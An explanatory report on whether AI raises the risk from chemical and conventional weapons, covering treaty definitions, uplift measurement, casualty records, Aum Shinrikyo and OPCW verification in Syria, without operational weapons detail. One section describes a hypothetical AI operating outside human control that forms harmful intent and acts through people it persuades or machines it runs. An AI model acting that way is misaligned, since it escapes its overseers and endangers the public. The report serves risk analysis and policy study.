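# How AI changes the risk from chemical and conventional weapons

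## What counts as a chemical or a conventional weapon, and what would it mean for AI to raise the risk?

Chemical weapons kill or injure through the toxic action of a chemical on the body. Conventional weapons, such as guns, bombs, missiles and armed drones, harm people mainly through blast, impact or fire. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements it. No treaty bans conventional weapons as a class. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant to both kinds of weapon. Chemists use it to plan how to make molecules, armed forces use it to find targets, and anyone with a phone can ask a chatbot technical questions. Whether this makes a catastrophe more likely or more severe depends partly on how we define "weapon" and "risk".

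### Purpose, not substance

Article II of the CWC defines a toxic chemical as any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently harm people or animals by interfering with life processes. This covers many everyday substances, and each counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The treaty uses this rule, called the general purpose criterion, instead of defining chemical weapons by a list of poisons.

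The permitted purposes are peaceful ones (industry, farming, research, medicine), protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the treaty does not define "chemical weapons purposes" and only lists the purposes that remain lawful. The condition about quantities makes the rule easier to enforce, because inspectors cannot observe an owner's intentions but can compare a stock with the use its owner claims for it.

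Chlorine and the cylinders that hold it are ordinary industrial goods, but they become a chemical weapon when someone uses them to harm people. World output of chlorine exceeds 55 million tonnes a year, according to The Trench, a specialist site on chemical weapons. On 1 October 2016, chlorine injured people in Kafr Zeita, in Syria's Hama governorate. The OPCW's fact-finding mission concluded that an industrial chlorine cylinder had served as the weapon (OPCW, 2022). In a later report, the OPCW team that identifies perpetrators held the Syrian air force responsible (OPCW, 2026). The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a military helicopter had released the cylinder, injuring 35 named people and affecting dozens more, according to the summary in EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service. In March, the OPCW (2026) added that industrial gas cylinders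 have multiple uses.

The criterion also means that a chemical listed in the CWC is not always a weapon. The treaty's three lists, called schedules, set out which chemicals states must declare and inspectors must check. A chemical can qualify for Schedule 1 because of a history as a weapon or because it has, in the words of the criteria published by the OPCW (2019), a "high potential for use in activities prohibited under this Convention". Member states may still transfer these chemicals to each other for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. Chlorine is on no schedule, and in the view of The Trench, it is traded in such large volumes that no inspection scheme could work. According to the treaty's annex, "these Schedules do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Purpose also decides the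 status of tear gas, which police may use against a riot but which becomes a chemical weapon when an army uses it as a method of warfare.

The ban therefore covers a new molecule, including one designed with AI, as soon as someone develops it as a weapon, even if it appears on no list. However, the lists that inspectors work from may well lag behind new chemistry.

### Why conventional weapons have no comparable ban

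*Conventional arms and the arms trade*, a basic guide from the United Nations, describes conventional weapons as "perhaps more easily defined by what they are not", meaning nuclear, chemical or biological. Conventional weapons range from pistols to warships.

States have never banned conventional weapons as a whole because they regard most of them as legitimate. The UN Charter does not forbid members to own and use conventional arms in line with international law. For that reason, *Conventional arms*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), notes that diplomats in this field talk more of arms control than of disarmament. Total bans exist only for particular weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, namely anti-personnel landmines (under a 1997 convention) and cluster munitions (under a 2008 convention). A 1980 convention restricts some others, including incendiary weapons, booby-traps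 and blinding lasers, and the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 regulates sales.

"Raising the risk" means something slightly different for chemical and conventional weapons. Any use of a chemical weapon is unlawful. Conventional weapons already kill people every day, some of them lawfully, so AI's effect there is a change in the existing death toll. Better missile guidance might break no rule, but it could increase deaths if commanders fire more missiles, or reduce deaths if fewer missiles miss their targets.

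### Likelihood, severity and the stages of an effort

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. With weapons it helps to split the probability once more. The number of successful attacks depends on how many actors try and on what share of them succeed. Severity is the number of people whom each success harms. Expected harm over a given period is then roughly

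*attempts × share that succeed × people harmed per success*

and because these quantities multiply, modest rises in all three can compound into a large one.

AI need not affect the number of attempted attacks, the share that succeed and their severity in the same way. A chatbot that makes a plot look feasible could increase the number of attempts without improving anyone's chance of success. If most of the added attempts came from incompetent people, the share that succeed would fall. Sound advice on overcoming a practical obstacle raises that share. A more toxic compound makes an attack more severe, but only if the attacker can make and release it.

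The formula also gives the same total for a hundred attacks that injure ten people each as for a single attack that injures a thousand, though most people would call only the single large attack a catastrophe. Evidence that AI makes crude attacks more common is therefore weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, unless crude attacks sometimes turn into very large ones.

Every weapon effort must go through much the same stages. Someone must want to do harm (intent), work out how to do it (plan), obtain what the plan requires (materials), turn that into something that works (production), and bring it to the victims (delivery). Analysts divide this sequence differently. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes a test by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, of whether its GPT-4 model helped students and experts with biological threats. The test used five stages, from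 ideation to release. It left out intent, which a test on volunteers probably could not measure.

An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so help matters only at a stage where he would otherwise have got stuck. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the organisation's scientific advisers, names the barriers that have historically held back the illicit making of highly toxic chemicals. They are access to starting materials, specialised equipment and supply chains, and the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and find hard to put in writing. Advice can make up for some missing skill, but it does not by itself provide equipment or regulated materials.

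In the attack on Kafr Zeita, by contrast, an air force already had the intent and the means of delivery, and the chemical was an existing industrial product, so software for designing molecules would not have helped. Attackers who use conventional weapons often skip production too, because the weapon comes finished from a factory or a shop. No single figure for "the effect of AI on weapons risk" could be right for all these cases, because the stage that holds an attacker back varies so much between them.

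### Five ways in for AI

**AI can advise an attacker.** A general-purpose model can explain, troubleshoot and tailor its answers to the user's situation. Bengio and colleagues report that such models let novices find and understand relevant information faster than they could with internet searches alone. They also report substantial uncertainty about how much this adds to the overall risk, and some experts argue that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures are still serious obstacles for novices. The models help mainly with planning, and to some extent with production, where they can give advice that would otherwise come from an experienced colleague.

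**As a scientific tool.** Specialised software predicts the properties of molecules and does synthesis planning, which means working out the steps to make a target molecule. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* concludes that these tools can lower technical barriers and shorten the search for a workable route. It also draws attention to automated laboratories. Customers of a cloud laboratory order experiments over the internet, and in a self-driving laboratory software also chooses the next experiment. Until recently, only chemists could get much out of any of these tools. Developers are now adding chat interfaces to chemical design software, but Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much more accessible this makes the tools. If it makes them much more accessible, the distinction between a tool for experts and an adviser for novices will soon disappear.

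AI can be part of the weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A targeting support system proposes or ranks targets, and people decide whether to attack. Both are used mainly in conventional warfare, at the delivery stage, and neither requires its user to learn any chemistry. They can affect how often forces attack and how many people each attack harms.

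**As an actor outside human control.** In this case, the intent to cause harm would not come from a person. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. On evidence published before December 2025, they judged that systems of the time lacked the capabilities, and they found experts deeply divided on whether the most extreme outcomes are plausible. AI has advanced quickly since then, so that judgement will date quickly. Like a human attacker, such a system would still need to obtain materials, produce the weapon and deliver it, whether through people it persuaded or paid or through machines it could operate.

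**AI can also help defenders.** The OPCW's advisers think AI could help check states' formal declarations of their chemicals and facilities for inconsistencies, identify chemicals from instrument readings and train inspectors. These uses could reduce the share of weapons efforts that succeed, or deter some from starting. But attackers can use much of the same software. For example, a model that predicts toxicity can help a defender anticipate a threat, but it can also help someone else create one.

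### Uplift, and the choice of a baseline

The usual measure of what an AI adviser contributes is uplift: how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with AI than with the other help available, such as a web search. In symbols,

*uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with other available help)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one novice in a hundred completes a task using a search engine and three in a hundred complete it using a chatbot. The uplift can be described as two percentage points or as a tripling of the success rate. Both are correct, but they give very different impressions, so it helps to check which one a headline uses.

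An estimate of the risk a model adds should subtract what its users could do without it, because a model that recites a textbook gives them little that the textbook would not. Judging the model by how alarming its answers look would count information already available in a library as risk from the model. The subtraction also suits the decision that developers and governments face, because withholding a model or adding safeguards to it can at best remove the difference that the model makes.

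That difference can be negative. Language models sometimes invent chemical reactions, as *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* points out, and a user who trusts them may do worse than one who never asked. The word "uplift" suggests that the difference is positive. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for common standards, contrasts it with the neutral "treatment effect" of medical trials, which can be positive, null or negative. The same paper documents how loosely people use the term. RAND, a research organisation, uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute defines it in terms of bad actors and harmful tasks. When OpenAI has used the word, it has meant the improvement of one model version over another, not a change in human performance.

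Even with the definition settled, the baseline, meaning how well people do without AI, is hard to measure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI, notes that search engines now have AI built in, and that participants who are supposed to work without AI can use a chatbot at home. Either problem inflates the comparison group's results and so makes AI's contribution look smaller than it is.

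Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the amount by which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. By this measure, a new model that barely improves on its predecessor adds almost no risk, but a long series of such releases can add a lot. A developer who reports low marginal risk and a critic who says that AI has made attacks much easier could both be right, because they are using different baselines.

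Evidence of uplift on a task is also not enough to establish a change in risk. Researchers cannot have volunteers make chemical weapons, and even studying AI assistance could breach national law or the CWC, so they often test harmless procedures that resemble the real ones. An estimate of risk has to consider success at one such procedure together with all the stages the trial left out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes this approach to biological weapons. It assumes that AI mainly made steps on the existing pathway easier, and that there had been no credible claims of AI suggesting previously unknown pathways. Those assumptions date from August 2025 and could fail as models improve, but the same approach applies to chemical weapons.

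### Rival risks, or one risk altering another

People who set priorities often rank AI against weapons of mass destruction, which works badly because the two risks overlap. Ranking is a reasonable way to divide a budget between unrelated dangers, but a chemical attack planned with a chatbot belongs in both categories and has to be counted twice or left out of one. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* more accurately calls AI a "cross-cutting issue" for chemical science and international security. It is more useful to compare how much harm these weapons would do with AI as it is and how much they would do without it, which is the question behind uplift applied to the whole world.

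Framed this way, AI can also reduce the risk, if it helps defenders more than attackers. The framing changes the practical advice too. Someone who sees AI and these weapons as competing risks might move money from chemical inspectors to AI safety researchers as AI improves. But if AI makes the knowledge needed for an attack easier to get, prevention depends more on the remaining barriers, and controls on materials and equipment become more valuable.

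## How much harm have chemical weapons done, and what has limited it?

Chemical weapons have killed far fewer people than conventional weapons, both in total and in the worst single attacks. Our World in Data's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* estimates that chemical and biological weapons together have killed more than 100,000 people and injured over a million from the First World War onwards. Most of those deaths occurred in that war. How AI changes the risk depends partly on why the toll has been low. If would-be attackers have mainly lacked skill, software that gives advice could remove part of that obstacle, but it would do much less to overcome gas masks or governments' preference not to use the weapons at all.

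### The record in war

Germany made the first successful lethal gas attack at Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915. The chlorine killed more than 1,000 French and Algerian soldiers within minutes and wounded about 4,000, according to *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008). By the armistice, gas had caused roughly 1.3 million casualties, including 90,000 deaths. About one gas casualty in fourteen died, and gas caused about 1% of the war's 9 to 10 million deaths.

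These figures are uncertain. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* (2016) calls the data "inherently inaccurate" and finds dependable figures for only France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which together had 496,000 killed and wounded. More than half of the usual total of 1.3 million therefore comes from less reliable estimates. Fitzgerald thinks the official count of about 5,200 civilian casualties is much too low.

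The next war with chemical attacks on a comparable scale began in 1980, when Iraq invaded Iran. Between 188,015 and 217,489 Iranians died and 398,587 were injured, 52,000 of them by chemical weapons, according to figures cited in *Reliability and Validity of the Persian Version of Templer Death Anxiety Scale-Extended*, a study of Iranian veterans. *A 39 Year mortality study of survivors exposed to sulfur mustard agent* cites 2,000 immediate deaths from mustard gas and 3,500 from nerve agents, which would be just under 3% of the Iranian dead. A table compiled by SGR, a British organisation of scientists, gives about 20,000 deaths, with a question mark, which would still be only about a tenth of the Iranian dead.

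Counts of the survivors differ too. *Healthcare Utilization and Expenditures among Iranian Chemical Warfare Survivors* reports that Iran's veterans' foundation has registered 64,190 survivors. *A case control study of cardiovascular health* puts the number of victims above 100,000 because the long-term effects still cause casualties. Death counts are a poor measure of the harm because chemical weapons also leave so many people with damaged lungs and eyes.

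*Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, a review of 121 instances since antiquity, counts 2.93 million deaths and 2.11 million injuries, which is far out of line with other published totals. On battlefields, gas has injured many times more people than it has killed, so the excess of deaths over injuries suggests that the review includes the murder of captives, probably in the Nazi gas chambers. Most counts of chemical warfare leave those murders out. They were the worst mass killing with toxic chemicals, and they required complete state control over the victims but no advanced weapon.

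### The largest single attacks

| Attack | Weapon | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Air raid on Tokyo, March 1945 | Incendiary bombs | 80,000–100,000 |
| Halabja, Iraq, March 1988 | Mustard gas and nerve agents | 3,200–5,000 |
| Ypres, Belgium, April 1915 | Chlorine | More than 1,000 |
| Ghouta, Syria, August 2013 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 400–1,400 |
| Oklahoma City, April 1995 | Truck bomb | 168 |
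| Tokyo subway, March 1995 | Sarin | 12–13 |

The Iraqi government attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical weapons two days after Iran captured it, injuring 7,000 to 10,000 people in addition to those it killed. One night of conventional bombing in 1945 killed at least sixteen times as many people as the highest estimate of deaths at Halabja.

The range for Ghouta, a district outside Damascus, comes from SGR's table, which draws on secondary sources, so it shows little more than how far the estimates differ. The United Nations described the 2013 sarin attack there as the most significant confirmed use of chemical weapons against civilians since 1988, according to *Short and long-term health consequences of the 2013 Sarin attack in Ghouta*, which found very little peer-reviewed research on the attack.

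Casualty figures for the Tokyo sarin attack vary, even though the police and hospitals could count carefully. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, gives 12 deaths, 54 people severely injured, 980 moderately affected and over 5,000 who sought medical help. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* cites police figures of 13 deaths and 6,226 injury reports. About 6,000 people were injured, but only about a thousand of them had more than mild effects. Four weeks later, two men with a home-made truck bomb killed about thirteen times as many people in Oklahoma City.

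Governments have also used nerve agents to assassinate individuals. Kim Jong-nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, died after being poisoned with VX at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. The former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter survived poisoning with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, came into contact with it months later and died. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a similar poisoning in 2020. These operations killed two people in all, and they are weak evidence about mass attacks or what amateurs can do. In *Addressing Chemical Terrorism*, Mauroni distinguishes such plots from terrorism and adds that many chemical terrorist incidents cause far fewer than mass casualties.

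The data on terrorism support him. Tin, Pepper and colleagues searched the Global Terrorism Database, which is compiled from media reports, and found 347 chemical incidents between 1970 and 2018, with 921 deaths and 13,361 injuries. On average, fewer than three people died per incident, and the Tokyo attack alone accounts for more than a third of the injuries. *Regional Variation in Causes of Injuries among Terrorism Victims* reports that the same database held about 125,000 possible terrorist attacks of every kind for 1970 to 2013, so chemical attacks are about 0.3% of the total.

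Chemical terrorist attacks also became rarer after 2016. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) counted 32 incidents that year, the peak, but only three to five a year by 2020 and 2021. The study could not establish why. The deadliest incident in its data killed 200 people with a chemical that the database does not classify. Still, the US National Academies, a scientific advisory body, conclude in a summary accompanying their report *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) that terrorist groups have done more harm with chemical agents than with biological or radiological ones.

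### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious cult behind the Tokyo attack, ran the best-documented non-state chemical weapons programme. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that only his followers would survive a coming global war. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, estimates that the cult had 20,000 to 40,000 members worldwide, and one of its leaders put its net worth in March 1995 at about $1.5 billion. Few terrorist groups have had comparable resources. The cult had its first toxin laboratory by 1990, and its repeated attempts at biological attacks over the next five years caused no recorded injuries. It also built a chemical plant intended to produce sarin in nearly military quantities.

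In June 1994, Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges who were about to rule on a lawsuit against it. The attack killed seven people, or eight by later counts. The cult attacked the subway nine months later. By Olson's account, it had learned of planned police raids and wanted to kill as many police officers as possible before the raids began. The raids went ahead within 48 hours, and police arrested more than 200 key members. The two sarin attacks killed about 20 people and failed to achieve the cult's aim of overthrowing the Japanese state.

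*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest inquiry into why the cult fell so far short. It draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, and much of what it found concerns management. Senior figures did much of the work themselves, even driving the trucks, and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The Japanese police were "remarkably lax", but their occasional moves against the cult led it to shelve its weapons programmes several times.

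Aum also lacked skilled people, who were much harder to hire than equipment was to buy. Olson describes the scientists and engineers it recruited as mostly young and inexperienced. After an accident put the plant out of service in the summer of 1994, the cult tried and failed to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers to help restart it.

Such groups can still be dangerous. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) argues that only technical shortcomings kept the subway attack from causing tens of thousands of casualties. The CNAS study, highlighted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), concluded that the cult's chemical programme was more capable than the Tokyo attack suggested. The cult's plant was idle at the time and the police were about to arrive, so the death toll in Tokyo probably understates what Aum could have done with another undisturbed year. Danzig was also struck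 that the cult tried again after every failure.

### The tacit knowledge argument

Many scholars explain cases like this by tacit knowledge. The most developed version comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University who studied the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that gathering the right information and expertise does not guarantee a weapon. She has since applied the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her argument can be set out in four premises.

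1. Written instructions are incomplete. They hold only what their authors could put into words, and leave out know-how that the authors may not realise they have.
2. The missing part is slow to acquire. People gain it through years of practice or by working beside someone who already has it. Some of it belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up.
3. Instructions also have to be adapted to each new site, because equipment, supplies and staff differ. Adapting them takes skill and repeated trials.
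4. Covert groups learn badly. Most start with little relevant expertise, and the secrecy that protects them from the police also keeps their members from sharing problems and correcting mistakes.

If all four hold, a group that gets good instructions from a library or a chatbot is still far from having a working weapon. A novice also cannot tell when the instructions are wrong.

Her main evidence is the Soviet anthrax programme. The institute that designed the weapon sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce it until the designers came to work alongside them. Adapting production to the site took three more years, and the whole transfer took five, even though this was a well-funded state programme with trained staff. Reviewers of her book in ISSF's *Roundtable 9-3*, a forum for historians of international security,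 accepted that the difficulty applies to both small groups and states.

The example supports the first three premises well, but it shows only a delay, since the factory eventually succeeded. It also concerns a living organism rather than a chemical.

### Is chemistry different?

Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the CNAS study, said at its launch that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". Universities teach practical chemistry to very large numbers of students, many of whom go on to work in industry, so much of the skill that is scarce in weapons biology is common in chemistry. Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, likewise concluded from the Aum case that a non-state group could make chemical agents. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself notes that interruptions are particularly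 damaging to biological programmes because biological agents are so sensitive to their surroundings.

Aum's chemical and biological programmes had the same leaders, money and secrecy, but the chemical one killed people and the biological one injured nobody. Bad management alone therefore cannot explain why the biological programme failed. The difference fits Danzig's view that chemistry is easier, but the cult may also have had better chemists than biologists. Olson notes that it had little success in recruiting biologists, and its chief biological expert was a virologist working on bacteria.

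A second group, Islamic State, has since used a chemical warfare agent, and its results, like Aum's, were modest. In August 2015, when it held cities in Iraq and Syria, it attacked Kurdish forces at Makhmur with mustard gas, affecting about 60 people, four of them seriously.

Other critics accept that the barriers were once high but think technology is lowering them. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?* quotes RAND president Jason Matheny and his co-authors, who wrote of biological weapons that "those barriers are falling apart". For chemistry, the OPCW's advisers expect automated laboratories to reduce dependence on tacit expertise, though whether they do will depend on what the machines can do.

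The tacit knowledge argument probably holds for chemical weapons, but in a weaker form. Lack of skill has limited how many people each attack harms more than how many attacks occur. The National Academies found chemical terrorism incidents in 47 countries, many involving commonly available chemicals, and most of these needed little expertise. An attack on the scale of Halabja requires laboratory chemistry, large-scale production and delivery, and ordinary chemistry courses do not teach the last two for weapons.

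### Materials, the norm and military value

Aum bought first-rate equipment over the counter, and CNAS notes that the materials it needed were also sold openly. The CWC was not yet in force. Writing in the months after the subway attack, Smith and Sidel (1995) argued in *Can We Prevent the Use of Chemical Weapons by Terrorists?* that the treaty would hinder terrorists even though its drafters had states in mind. A government that must account to inspectors for certain chemicals has to know who in its territory makes and buys them.

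Export controls also make a shortage of skill worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that they force a covert programme to piece together equipment and materials that come from several sources and may not be compatible. The group then has to do its own research to make them work together, which exposes gaps in its knowledge.

Governments have the skill and materials to make chemical weapons, so something else must restrain them, and revulsion is part of it. According to UNODA's *Chemical Weapons*, public outrage after the First World War led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical weapons in war. The norm has held in most wars since, but Iraq violated the protocol throughout the 1980s, and Syria's air force attacked Kafr Zeita with chlorine three years after Syria joined the CWC. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) reports that Russia continues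 to use chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in Ukraine.

Armies may also avoid gas because it has served them poorly. At Ypres it opened a gap 6 kilometres wide in the French line, but the German command had no large force ready to advance through it, and within days the two sides again faced each other from the same fortifications. By 1916 the British had a respirator that protected soldiers against most of the agents in use. Fitzgerald estimates that more than 5,500 university-trained scientists and technicians worked on chemical weapons during the war, along with tens of thousands of industrial workers, and that factories produced more than 124,000 tons of gas. That is more than a ton for every person gas killed. History News Network describes the result as "little overall military advantage".

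It is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from the norm against chemical weapons and how much from their poor performance, since either would lead well-equipped armies to avoid them. When the victims have no protection, poor performance is no longer a reason for restraint, and only the norm remains. It did not prevent the attacks on Halabja and Ghouta, where people had no gas masks.

### The baseline for judging AI

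From 1970 to 2018, there were about seven recorded incidents of chemical terrorism a year worldwide, which killed about 19 people a year. If AI doubled the number of attacks and changed nothing else, it would add about 19 deaths a year, far fewer than guns and bombs cause. A large increase in expected harm would have to come from rare attacks much more severe than usual.

AI's advice adds little for a state with a chemical industry, because such states have held back mostly by choice. A lone amateur lacks nearly everything, including materials and a means of delivery. AI could most change the prospects of a group like Aum, with money, intent and patience but too few experienced people. There is one well-documented example of such a group and one or two partial ones, which is far too few to estimate how often another will appear or how many people it would kill with better advice.

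Arnold and Mauroni would still start from the record. They argue that policymakers keep preparing for imagined attacks while neglecting the chemical weapons already in use, and that a scenario can be possible without being plausible. This is a good reason not to treat every scenario as a forecast. But the record, though a good estimate of the risk without AI, is a poor guide to the risk with it, because it comes almost entirely from a period when would-be attackers had no capable AI to consult. The recorded harm is also low partly because of controls and norms that could weaken.

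The estimate has also become harder to keep up to date. The University of Maryland runs a database of non-state groups' attempts to use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The US government stopped funding it in 2024, and its staff still collect data but no longer have the resources to maintain the database. If AI has begun to increase the number of attempts, researchers may be slow to notice.

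## How well has the Chemical Weapons Convention been verified?

If AI made chemical weapons easier to develop, the OPCW's inspectors would be among those who had to detect them. They have verified the destruction of every stockpile that member states declared. But Syria hid weapons from them for more than a decade, and they found those weapons only after its government fell.

### How the inspections work

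A state that joins the CWC has to declare any chemical weapons it holds, the plants that made them and the parts of its civilian industry that work with relevant chemicals. The OPCW's Technical Secretariat then checks whether the declaration is accurate. The Secretariat had about 500 staff in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*.

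At a declared weapons site, inspectors count the munitions and containers and compare the totals with the declaration. The state destroys the weapons itself, under a plan approved by the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, and inspectors confirm that the destruction is irreversible. The state must also destroy its former weapons factories or convert them to peaceful use. Inspectors keep visiting converted plants even ten years afterward. In the months before March 2026, they visited one in Russia and one in Iraq, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

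The OPCW's contact with countries that never had chemical weapons is mostly through inspections of their chemical industry. In 2025 it carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries. Seventy were at facilities that handle chemicals listed in the treaty's schedules. The other 130 were at plants that make unlisted chemicals. The treaty covers these plants because some could be adapted to make weapons.

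Any member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The inspected state has no right to refuse, although it may shield secrets unrelated to the treaty. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Challenge inspections are the treaty's main tool against hidden weapons, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, even against Syria, and the director-general's long account of the OPCW's work in March 2026 mentions none. Governments are probably reluctant partly because one that accuses another and finds nothing will be embarrassed and may face a request in return.

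When someone alleges an attack, the OPCW can send experts to interview witnesses and collect samples, which independent laboratories then analyse. In Syria, a Fact-Finding Mission establishes whether an attack took place, and an Investigation and Identification Team identifies who carried it out. Member states voted in June 2018 to create the second team's mandate, which covers only Syria. They would have to decide case by case whether to authorise similar investigations in other countries.

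### The declared stockpiles

By early 2001, the United States, Russia, India and South Korea had declared 69,863 tonnes of chemical agents and nearly 8.4 million munitions and containers, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. Much of this was nerve agent, which is far deadlier than chlorine or mustard gas. Later declarations, including Syria's, added comparatively little.

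Destruction was slow. Only about 7% of the total had been destroyed by early 2001, and the United States finished last, in July 2023. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, said the whole effort took 26 years (Arias (2024), *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW*). Some old weapons outside those stockpiles remain. Japan abandoned large numbers of chemical munitions in China during the Second World War, and by the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, or about 86%.

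Destroying the declared weapons was a real achievement, and there is little reason to doubt the figures, because inspectors could count the weapons and watch their destruction, and the owners had chosen to give them up. India and South Korea even declared stocks whose existence they had denied for years. The wider record also looked good for a long time. Caves and Carus (2022) write in *Controlling Chemical Weapons in the New International Order* that no member state was known to have used chemical weapons in the treaty's first 15 years.

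The declared stockpiles include only what governments chose to report. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) called the end of these stockpiles "a great success", but by then the OPCW had spent nine years questioning one of the declarations.

### Syria's declaration and the years of gaps

The UN and several governments investigated the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013 and concluded that President Bashar al-Assad's forces had carried it out, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the CWC on 14 September.

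Syria declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons. The OPCW has since verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014. *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says observers once thought the programme had been eliminated by 2016.

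From 2014 onwards, the OPCW's own experts found gaps and contradictions in Syria's account of its chemical weapons programme. They grouped these into 26 outstanding issues, of which only seven have been resolved. The other 19 concern possibly large amounts of chemical agents and munitions that Syria never declared or that inspectors could not verify, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

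Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018, and the United States responded with air strikes both times (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Assad's government denied ever using chemical weapons. The OPCW's identification team has reported on seven incidents in Syria, most recently the chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The OPCW also confirmed that Islamic State used chemical weapons in the war (Associated Press, 2026).

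In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, declare its remaining weapons and settle the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states suspended several of its rights under the treaty. That was a serious diplomatic penalty, but Assad could tolerate it. More than three years later he was still in power and had not complied. In July 2025 Arias described the period as ["11 years of obstruction by the former regime"](OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025)).

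### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Assad lost power in December 2024. Israel then bombed known chemical weapons sites in Syria, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from radicals. The new government under Ahmed al-Sharaa promised to cooperate, and OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025. The OPCW had reason to suspect more than 100 locations beyond the 26 Assad had declared.

By May 2026 the inspectors had visited more than 20 of these locations, collected 19 samples and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. In January the Syrian authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes holding more than 50,000 pages, and in March three more with over 7,500. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents.

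In August 2025, former experts of the Syrian regime told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but poor security delayed the visit until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw parts that may have come from the cylinders. Syria opened an investigation, but inspectors can no longer examine the original cylinders.

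The team had to leave Syria on 17 March because of the US-Israeli war with Iran. It returned in the spring, and in May the OPCW reported that the team had found "dozens" of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. SOFX's *Syria Recovers Sarin Components and Undeclared Munitions From Three Assad-Era Sites* (2026), an article on a defence news site, puts the number of rockets and bombs at more than 70. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

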